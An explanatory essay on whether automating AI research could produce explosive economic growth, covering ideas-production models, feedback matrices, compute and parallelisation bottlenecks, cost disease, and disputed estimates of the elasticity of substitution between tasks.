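Some growth economists start from a different premise, that lasting productivity growth comes from new ideas, which come from research. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, infer the stock of ideas from the number of people looking for them. In their data, research effort grew by 4.2% a year and productivity from ideas by 1.61%, so 1% more research eventually raises productivity by about 0.38%. They attribute more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity (the share of workers who do research).

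Charles Jones, one of those authors, later did a similar analysis for the same period. Population growth, which increases the number of potential researchers, explained around 20% of US growth. More education, a better match between people and jobs, and rising research intensity around the world explained over 80%.

Neither estimate of R&D's share can be compared directly with Erdil and Barnett's fifth, because both combine research with education and assume that productivity growth comes from research. If a warehouse manager finds a better way to stack pallets, the gain is credited to research. However, the approach does include foreign research, which the official accounting misses. American firms use ideas from Germany, Japan and China, but US data on R&D spending don't cover the work that produced them. Many improvements in management also began as research.

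This reply does real damage to the claim that research has been a minor source of growth. It does not overturn the comparison with labour, because an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.38 is still only half to two-thirds of 0.6. But it greatly extends the period in which research is the better use of AI workers. At 0.3, the crossover in the earlier all-or-nothing comparison comes when AI workers outnumber today's workforce by 18 to one, instead of at three-quarters of its size. (Nobody should rely on constant elasticities over that range.)

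### If AI research goes first

Several features of AI research favour early automation. It is done on computers, its results are often quick to check, few regulations require a person to do it, and the people it would replace are very expensive. AI companies also understand the work better than they understand nursing or property sales, and they own detailed records of how their staff do it. A table of medical scientists' tasks is therefore weak evidence of how easily AI research could be automated.

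This undermines the order of events Erdil and Barnett predicted, but only narrows their claim about value. A laboratory that automates its research gets better models, and most of the money comes when customers use those models to answer calls or write contracts. Erdil and Barnett count that money as value from broad automation. Someone else could fairly credit the research that made it possible, just as one could credit either the electric motor's inventors or the factories that installed it.

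The two ways of counting lead to different forecasts only if automated research makes models improve much faster than they otherwise would. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it will, because experiments need compute as well as ideas. They expect AI to improve mainly through investment in computing. Formal growth models can be used to examine whether a feedback loop could overcome that limit.

### Health and other things GDP misses

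A drug that gave retired people five more healthy years would be worth an enormous amount to them but might add very little to GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites this kind of problem as one reason it assumes such a low return on public research, and gives the National Institutes of Health as an example of an agency whose work does not appear in measures of growth.

The objection doesn't affect a forecast of GDP. But Erdil and Barnett deny that research would be the most "socially or economically valuable" use of AI, and the growth accounts are almost no evidence for the social half of that claim. They expect even medical progress to come mainly from automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. They may be right about what would speed up progress, especially where laboratories and trials cause the delay, but that doesn't establish how much a longer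 life is worth compared with cheaper paperwork.

### Do more productive researchers make firms grow faster?

Real R&D spending by US firms has nearly tripled since the late 1970s, while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. Many economists conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. If so, AI researchers would face the same falling returns as human ones. To test this, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents with Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately how many patents firms got from their research and how patents were related to growth, two steps that earlier work had combined.

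By the 2010s, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per real dollar of R&D as in the late 1970s. Earlier studies may have missed this because many looked only at publicly listed companies, whose patents per dollar fell. Citations from other firms' patents also rose per dollar, so trivial patents don't seem to explain the increase. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text resembles later patents more than earlier ones, rose per dollar too, although they surged during the PC and internet boom and then fell back.

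Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms as their research budgets changed, and found that the elasticity of patents to R&D spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48. At the higher figure, a firm that doubles its R&D spending gets about 39% more patents. Returns within a firm still diminish strongly, but less than they did before.

Firms with more new patents also grew faster. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's stock of patents went with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker from 1977 to 1982, and 3.7 points more from 2012 to 2017. Over the four decades, growth in patents predicted 27% of the sales growth of patenting firms. Growth was weak because the part that firms had in common, after Fort and colleagues accounted for their patents, declined from the 1990s onwards. From 2007 to 2012, new patents predicted a 2% rise in patenting firms' sales, but sales fell by 6%.

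These are correlations, and a firm that expects good years may well hire researchers and expand its sales force at the same time. Patents also miss ideas that firms keep secret. The 27% measures total sales growth, including growth from hiring, at less than 1% of US firms, so it isn't equivalent to Erdil and Barnett's figure of a fifth, though the two numbers are close.

The results are encouraging for automated research because they weaken the argument that extra researchers must bring rapidly falling returns. They also suggest that research may have contributed more than flat growth implies, if other forces were pulling growth down. But those forces would remain after AI researchers arrived. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests several. Ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest,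 the labour force grows more slowly, which means fewer start-ups, and large companies use political connections to hold off competitors.

The combined gain from research may also be smaller than the gains at individual firms suggest. In a Census Bureau working paper on US manufacturing, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), Ando, Bessen and Wang agree that research has become more effective at raising productivity, but they also find that new ideas now make rivals' technology obsolete sooner. If AI doubled every pump manufacturer's research at once, each might have more patents but about the same market share, though customers would still get better pumps.

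## Could feedback from AI research speed up the whole economy?

If AI does the research, a better model enlarges the research workforce, which could make up for ideas getting harder to find. Economists study this loop with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. The simplest versions model only AI progress, so forecasting explosive GDP growth requires a version that extends the loop to the rest of the economy.

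### The ideas equation

Let A stand for the stock of ideas and L for research effort. The stock grows at the rate

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, because teams that work at the same time may duplicate each other's results. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls these the "stepping-on-toes" and "fishing-out" effects.

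Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If λ and β are both 0.5, then once the stock of ideas has quadrupled, a team of the same size expands it at half the old rate, and the team has to quadruple in size to restore that rate. Jones suggested that growth had continued anyway because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

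Now let AI do all the research, and let A measure its algorithmic efficiency. On a fixed stock of chips, four times the efficiency means four times as many AI researchers, which is exactly enough to keep the growth rate steady. If λ were above 0.5, progress would speed up, and if it were below, progress would fade. The outcome depends on the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r. AI progress accelerates when r is above one. (This is the condition from the model of narrow and broad capabilities in other symbols. The direct effect of past discoveries is 1 − β, and the path through AI capability has a strength of λ.)

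Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published estimates of r for several kinds of software, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The estimates have wide margins of error, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

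This calculation does not include GDP. Ord also points out that A measures efficiency here, so the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, such as the number of AI researchers a laboratory could run, and not in its intelligence.

### When sectors improve one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts AI research inside a model of the whole economy. Co-author Anton Korinek now works at Anthropic's research institute but did this work before joining. In the model, AI software, computer hardware and general technology each have their own research, and progress in one helps the others. For instance, better software makes AI more useful for designing chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more computers and more research, which raise output further.

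A feedback matrix records the strength of all these links. Each row and its matching column stand for something that accumulates, such as software or hardware. The entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which a 1% increase in j raises the yearly addition to i, or M_ij = d log Ẋ_i / d log X_j. Growth becomes explosive when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds one.

An invented example with two sectors shows what that means arithmetically. It is not based on the real strength of the links.

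| | If software gets 1% better | If hardware gets 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in software rises by | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Yearly improvement in hardware rises by | 0.5% | 0.4% |

If software and hardware both get 1% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.9% (0.7 + 0.2 for software, 0.5 + 0.4 for hardware), so the largest eigenvalue is 0.9. Because this is below 1, the yearly improvements grow more slowly than software and hardware themselves, and percentage growth gradually falls.

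Suppose AI then takes over more of the programming. Software research depends more on chips, so the 0.2 rises to 0.4. The largest eigenvalue becomes (1.1 + √0.89)/2, or about 1.02, and growth accelerates. Neither sector could have produced this acceleration alone, because 1% better software still speeds up software research by only 0.7%, and 1% better hardware speeds up hardware research by only 0.4%.

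With an eigenvalue just above one, however, growth accelerates slowly. If software starts out improving by 10% a year and the two growth rates rise in step, software takes about 250 years to reach a rate of 20% a year. If the 0.2 had risen to 0.8 instead, the eigenvalue would be 1.2 and software would reach that rate in about 32 years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise warn in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the research, that an economy close to the threshold might take "many decades" to reach explosive growth.

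To find the threshold for the real economy, they use labour's share of income, estimates of how quickly returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks AI does in each sector. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate, and 13% would be enough for explosive growth, with no limit on the growth rate. Claude already leads more than 13% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, but AI would have to do that share of tasks in every sector, including nursing and construction, to reach the threshold.

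Which tasks AI takes over also matters. Returns to hardware research have historically diminished much more slowly than returns to other research, so automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating a task in ordinary production.

### A singularity within six years

In the main simulation, AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years the model reaches a singularity, a date at which its output becomes infinite. Ord doubts anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. He thinks that when a model has a singularity, something the model leaves out must take over before that point. A better reading of the result is that growth could become extremely fast within six years.

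The acceleration reaches GDP through work outside software research. If wages make up 60% of output and AI does 5% of what workers do, 1% more AI labour directly raises output by only 0.03%. Doubling AI labour adds about 2% to output, multiplying it by ten adds 7%, and by a million about 50%. By this direct route, AI would have to accelerate enormously before GDP growth changed much. The simulation's results are so dramatic because extra output also pays for more computers and research, and because AI helps improve hardware and general technology.

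Several of its assumptions are generous. It starts with software research already fully automated, which no company has achieved. It also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between AI tasks and human tasks is one, so human tasks can slow growth but never cap it. At that value, a hundred times as much office work would raise the heating firm's output tenfold, and more office work would raise it further.

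Davidson and colleagues think real economies have bottlenecks. When they add bottlenecks to their model, each further batch of AI workers contributes less, because the tasks that only people can do limit output. Explosive growth then requires AI to keep taking over new tasks fast enough to offset this effect. They show that this is possible, but the six-year figure comes from the version without bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

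### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The simulation models what would follow from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the gains from today's partial automation are already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration in AI. Basil Halperin belongs to both research groups, so they are not rivals.

The calibration uses Epoch AI's figures, in which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham's group also estimates that efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of efficiency requires about one doubling of research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort without more people or compute. That is about 15% more research effort per point, and one point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

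To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point over the 16 points. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

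The fourfold gain is probably too high because it comes from engineers' impressions of their own work. It also covers only the human part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of one third for staff's share of the cost of model training. If the same share applies to research, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60%, or only 3% per point.

The threshold could also be lower than 15%. The same paper cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training and other advances are included. If research inputs were still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But research inputs are probably growing faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

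The feedback loop was probably too weak in early 2026 to sustain an acceleration in research. It has probably become stronger since, because the newest models do more of the research and Cunningham and colleagues expect each additional point of capability to be worth more than the last. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up fits this, but it does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold for sustaining itself. Better tools can speed up research once without starting a continuing acceleration, and growth in Anthropic's staff and compute may also have contributed.

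Crossing the threshold might also bring only a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, efficiency would double and then stop rising. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, better programming can at most double the code's speed.

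Tadepalli's calibration, from October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that the other models combine. AI can become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or it can get more done on those tasks per unit of compute. An acceleration needs both. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

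He estimates that efficiency, the work AI gets from a unit of compute, has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of one. For the share of tasks, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He estimates that with each doubling, AI can take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. These figures give returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

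Naam complains that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task agents can handle. That alone would not change this result, because the calculation uses only the growth in that length. It would matter if the gap between benchmarks and real work were widening.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, since it depends on how widely he spread the inputs. More usefully, efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the combinations. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so a company that published reliable figures could settle much of the argument.

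### The supply of experiments

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Those researchers would also need compute to test their ideas, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to an acceleration through software alone. Adding more researchers may accomplish little if there isn't enough compute for their experiments.

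In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace research compute. They used data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests one can easily replace the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. This makes an acceleration more plausible, because automated researchers could make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments or choosing among them more carefully.

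The calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models. But a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

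If the elasticity is above one, the condition for an acceleration is the usual one, that r must exceed one. If it is below one, AI labour cannot drive an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. An acceleration would then require each discovery to make the next ones so much easier that human researchers could have started it by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data are too thin to choose between the two versions. There are 27 yearly observations from the four companies, and the amount of research compute is largely a guess. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for the second version. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute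 in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

The need for large experiments might also shrink. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and that more research might improve those predictions. But the computing power needed for training could still limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. If the best new methods work only at large scale, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually find methods it had too few chips to use. However, researchers may have found so many large-scale methods simply because companies kept building larger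 models.

More money for chips would loosen all of these limits, and here the economy comes back in. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include it:

core loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1.

In the core loop, AI improves AI with no extra spending. On their figures (9% against 15%), this loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the two spending loops would have to supply the other 0.4. The strength of both spending loops is proportional to the elasticity of economic output with respect to AI capability, so they contribute nothing if better AI does not raise output.

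There is little direct evidence on that elasticity for GDP. But "output" can also mean a single AI company's revenue, and in that case the spending loops are already running. Better models bring in customers and investors, whose money buys more chips. AI could accelerate for some time while GDP hardly moved, as long as AI companies kept attracting a growing share of the economy's money. That share can't grow forever, and Cunningham's group lists the possibility that the industry will "run out of GDP" among the best arguments against an acceleration. Beyond that point, AI spending could keep growing only if the wider economy sped up too.

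### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with unlimited chips, there may be a limit to how much research can usefully be done in parallel. The ideas equation allows for some duplication of effort, but it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there must be a limit. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them before starting again.

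AI research has similar delays. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. The researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of an AI model can share code and notes instantly, which is a big advantage over people, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

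In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel, such as systems that coordinate teams of agents. If that technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate but not cause it to keep rising.

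This weakens the case for estimating r from historical data. Companies have rarely had more researchers than they could use, so the data offer little evidence of what happens when they do. In Trammell's model, an r above one no longer guarantees an acceleration, though an r below one still rules it out. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem for the same length of time, and recording the team size at which extra agents stop helping. Ord's estimate of how much a team gains from extra agents is a start, but it doesn't show whether there is a ceiling or how quickly better coordination would raise it.

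Ord's own paper examines how long each round of the loop takes, from one improved system to the next. If that time is fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements become, because a finite number of rounds produces only a finite result. Progress could still be faster than exponential. Chan and colleagues report that the longest training runs now take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also treats training time as a major obstacle but finds plausible ways around it, such as continuing to improve a trained model instead of starting again.

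Feedback takes longer through the wider economy than through software research. A laboratory that finds a new algorithm can use it almost immediately, whereas money from higher output has to pay for chip factories and data centres that take years to build. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their main calibration. If software research does start to accelerate by itself, AI could advance a long way before the extra GDP has paid for any new factories.

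## How far do tasks that stay slow hold back output?

Most things people buy depend on at least one task that stays slow, such as the heating technician's drive to a house. These tasks cap output when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, meaning that more of one task can't easily make up for too little of another. The simulation that produced a singularity within six years left out this limit. Economists disagree about how high the cap is and how soon the economy could approach it.

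### Why spending moves to slow work

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use this pattern, known as "cost disease," to explain how automation can transform whole industries without raising the growth rate. In farming, for example, machines made food far cheaper, but people did not eat proportionately more, so they spent a larger share of their income on services that machines had barely improved.

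Computing has followed a similar course. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* about an article by Charles Jones. US income per person nevertheless kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since 1870. The share of business income that goes to computers rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, as Jones and Tonetti found in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Businesses use vastly more computing, but its price has fallen even faster. (The data are from 2024, before most of the current spending on AI chips.)

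When machines take over more tasks, a larger share of income goes to their owners, but that share falls as the machines' output gets cheaper. Aghion and colleagues work through a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and people still earn about two-thirds of national income even though they end up with almost no tasks, because the few things they do are essential and expensive.

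### How high is the ceiling?

The heating firm's formula had two kinds of work. For an economy with a great many equally important tasks, let xᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done and σ the elasticity of substitution. Output is

Y = (∫₀¹ xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where the integral is simply an average over all the tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents are both −1, and the formula becomes

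Y = 1 / (average of 1/xᵢ).

If every task starts at 1, output is also 1. If AI then makes half of the tasks unlimited, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks, the average of 1/x across all tasks falls to 0.5, and output doubles to 2. Output can't rise above 2 while the other half stay at 1.

That calculation assumes that the workers AI replaces do no other work. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. Then 1/x is 0.5 for half the tasks and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.25 and output quadruples. If AI takes over 90% of tasks, output can rise at most tenfold if the replaced workers stay idle and a hundredfold if they move.

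For any automated share a, the two limits are

- (1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay put,
- (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)) if they move.

In a model of AI research, Tadepalli proves the formula for workers who move and calls it the human-bottleneck bound. In that model, it gives the most that a fixed number of researchers could produce with unlimited AI labour. The formula is optimistic when applied to the whole economy, because an insurance clerk who loses their job may make a poor electrician, and additional electricians also need vans and cable.

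The formula also reproduces the cost disease. If half of the tasks become ten times as plentiful, rather than unlimited, and workers don't move between tasks, output rises by 82% at an elasticity of 0.5. The share of spending on those tasks falls from 50% to about 9%.

The last tasks to be automated matter most because the rise in the ceiling on output depends on the proportion of remaining human work that is automated. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers move to the tasks that remain, the ceiling quadruples each time the human share of tasks halves. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore raises the ceiling by the same factor as automating the first half of all tasks.

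Close to the ceiling, further improvement at tasks AI already does adds very little output. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks and the displaced workers stay idle. Output rises about 9.2-fold if AI is a hundred times as productive as people had been at those tasks, and tenfold if it is infinitely productive. To make much difference to GDP, automated AI research would then have to bring new tasks within AI's reach, not just make the same abilities cheaper.

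All of this depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows the limit on output, as a multiple of its starting level, for elasticities that economists have used in models of AI and growth.

| Elasticity | Half automated, workers stay | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
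| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 37 | 370 |

Two people who agree completely about what AI will be able to do could still differ twentyfold about how rich it could make the economy if one thinks the value is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.61.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.3 to estimate how much automation contributed to US growth. No official statistics track the share of tasks that machines have taken over, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each one was automated in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

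From this and the official productivity data, they calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. By their estimate, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if automation had stopped spreading in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Past growth therefore came mostly from giving machines more tasks, as we would expect from the formula.

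The 87% is uncertain. It falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% at 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows much about automation. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the "weak link" in their results. Their instructions also restricted the list to tasks that already existed in 1950. This excludes computer repair and every other human job that has appeared since, so 81% is probably too high for today's economy.

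The same paper estimates the one-off gain from unlimited AI, using the formula that assumes workers stay put. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and making everything it does infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and making it unlimited would raise GDP by only 18%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's later article gives a similar figure of 19% for AI that replaces half of all economic inputs. That figure fits an elasticity of 0.2.

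These gains are small partly because the examples assume that displaced office workers don't take other jobs. In the 18% example, those workers earned half of all wages before they were displaced. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, even with no extra equipment. Retraining on that scale would take years, so 18% may be nearer to the early effect and 48% to the later one.

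### A slow explosion

For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks (including research tasks), and the extra output pays for more research. Growth accelerates, but very slowly if automation continues at its historical pace. In the January version, income per person was 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version cut the 2060 figure to 13%, with growth reaching just 2.5% a year by 2075. Slides from May for Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) show 15%, apparently for the same year. These revisions don't change the conclusion that growth would accelerate slowly.

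In a second calibration, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March version, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate, so its early dates should not be taken literally.

Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that shows why the two forecasts are so different. Growth eventually explodes if

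(h + x/(1 − σ)) / g > 1,

where h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth rate of total output. They set h at 0.5% and g at 3%. With x at 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, the left side is about 0.98, just short of an explosion. With x at 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2.1.

Raising the elasticity alone to 0.5 gives 1.3. The cautious forecast is so close to the threshold that a fairly modest disagreement about the elasticity is enough to move it across. But crossing the threshold doesn't make growth fast straight away, and even at 2.1 the explosion takes decades.

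### Changing the tasks

One reply is that the list of tasks isn't fixed. Lifts once had operators, but passengers now press the buttons themselves. A boiler manufacturer could design a pump that customers replace themselves, which would eliminate the technician's drive without automating it. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox, but in their model somebody or something always has to do it.

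Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model firms that reorganise work so that AI can carry out several consecutive steps by itself. A small improvement in AI can then bring a large gain by making a longer chain worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, also find that automating one task changes the value of automating the others. In their model, the worker puts the time saved into the remaining tasks, and firms may need to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable. Both papers give good reasons not to add up the effects of automation task by task. Both are theoretical, so they don't show how quickly real firms will reorganise.

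Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that research will shift toward bottlenecks, because the cost disease makes slow tasks steadily more expensive and gives companies a growing reason to improve them. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this shift, since it assumes that a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern.

This is true, but companies also redesigned jobs and looked for ways to replace expensive labour throughout the twentieth century, and growth stayed near 2%. The objection holds only if AI makes redesign or targeted research faster than before. Automated AI research might do that if laboratories used it to develop skills AI currently lacks.

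### A disputed elasticity

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between tasks mostly come from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite one survey of that literature with an average of 0.3, and newer papers with values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits, because a firm can hand more tasks to machines when labour becomes expensive, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. Tadepalli notes that other models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on similar evidence.

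Jones and Tonetti's argument for a value below one is persuasive within its limits, and the falling income share of computers also suggests a value below one. But neither is precise enough to choose between the rows of the table.

The elasticity might also rise. Coey suggests that people and machines may do the bottleneck tasks together, so that better machines make people more productive there too. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the elasticity between labour and AI from costs instead of fixing it in advance. Training or adapting a model for a task costs the same whether a firm uses it ten times or ten million times, so automation becomes profitable first where the volume of work is large. If automated research made that adaptation cheap, AI could replace people in many low-volume tasks as well. That would make AI a better substitute for labour, but it wouldn't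 necessarily make one task a better substitute for another, because the pump would still need to be fitted however quickly the fault was diagnosed.

### Was the past too slow?

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that a century of gradual automation is weak evidence about systems that can learn almost anything. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

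It attributes the slow forecast almost entirely to the low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti's results contradict that, since their computer-industry scenario keeps the elasticity at 0.3 and growth still explodes. The pace of automation matters at least as much, and recent evidence on pace favours the critics. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's historical data machines took over less than 2% of the remaining human tasks a year.

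The index covers only work on computers, however, and a model's ability to do a job doesn't mean firms have handed the job over to it. Physical work is the harder part of the argument. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be comforting dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for at least several more decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The post argues that robot software mainly needs more data and computing, and that the main constraint on robots is now fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race that showed it could work.

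### If machines did everything

Nobody in this debate disputes that full automation would remove the limit human labour puts on output. If machines can do every task, output depends on the number and quality of machines, and both can grow quickly. Charles Jones argues that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back output.

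Jones and Tonetti tested how much the last few percent of tasks matter by running three versions of their model. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years if automation continues at its historical pace, but they diverge before 2060 if it moves at the computer industry's pace.

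Even then, some limits on output would remain. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to become one of the constraints once labour no longer is one. An economy of machines might ease these limits much faster than people could.

### How much work has to stay human?

The ceiling on output depends on the elasticity and on the share of work that only people can do. At an elasticity of 0.5, if workers can move between tasks, a human share of 20% allows output to grow 25-fold, 10% allows 100-fold, and 5% allows 400-fold. We can't tell from existing data which of these shares is right. ChatGPT's figure of 19% for 2023 is the share of work that machines had not yet taken over, which may include work they could do later.

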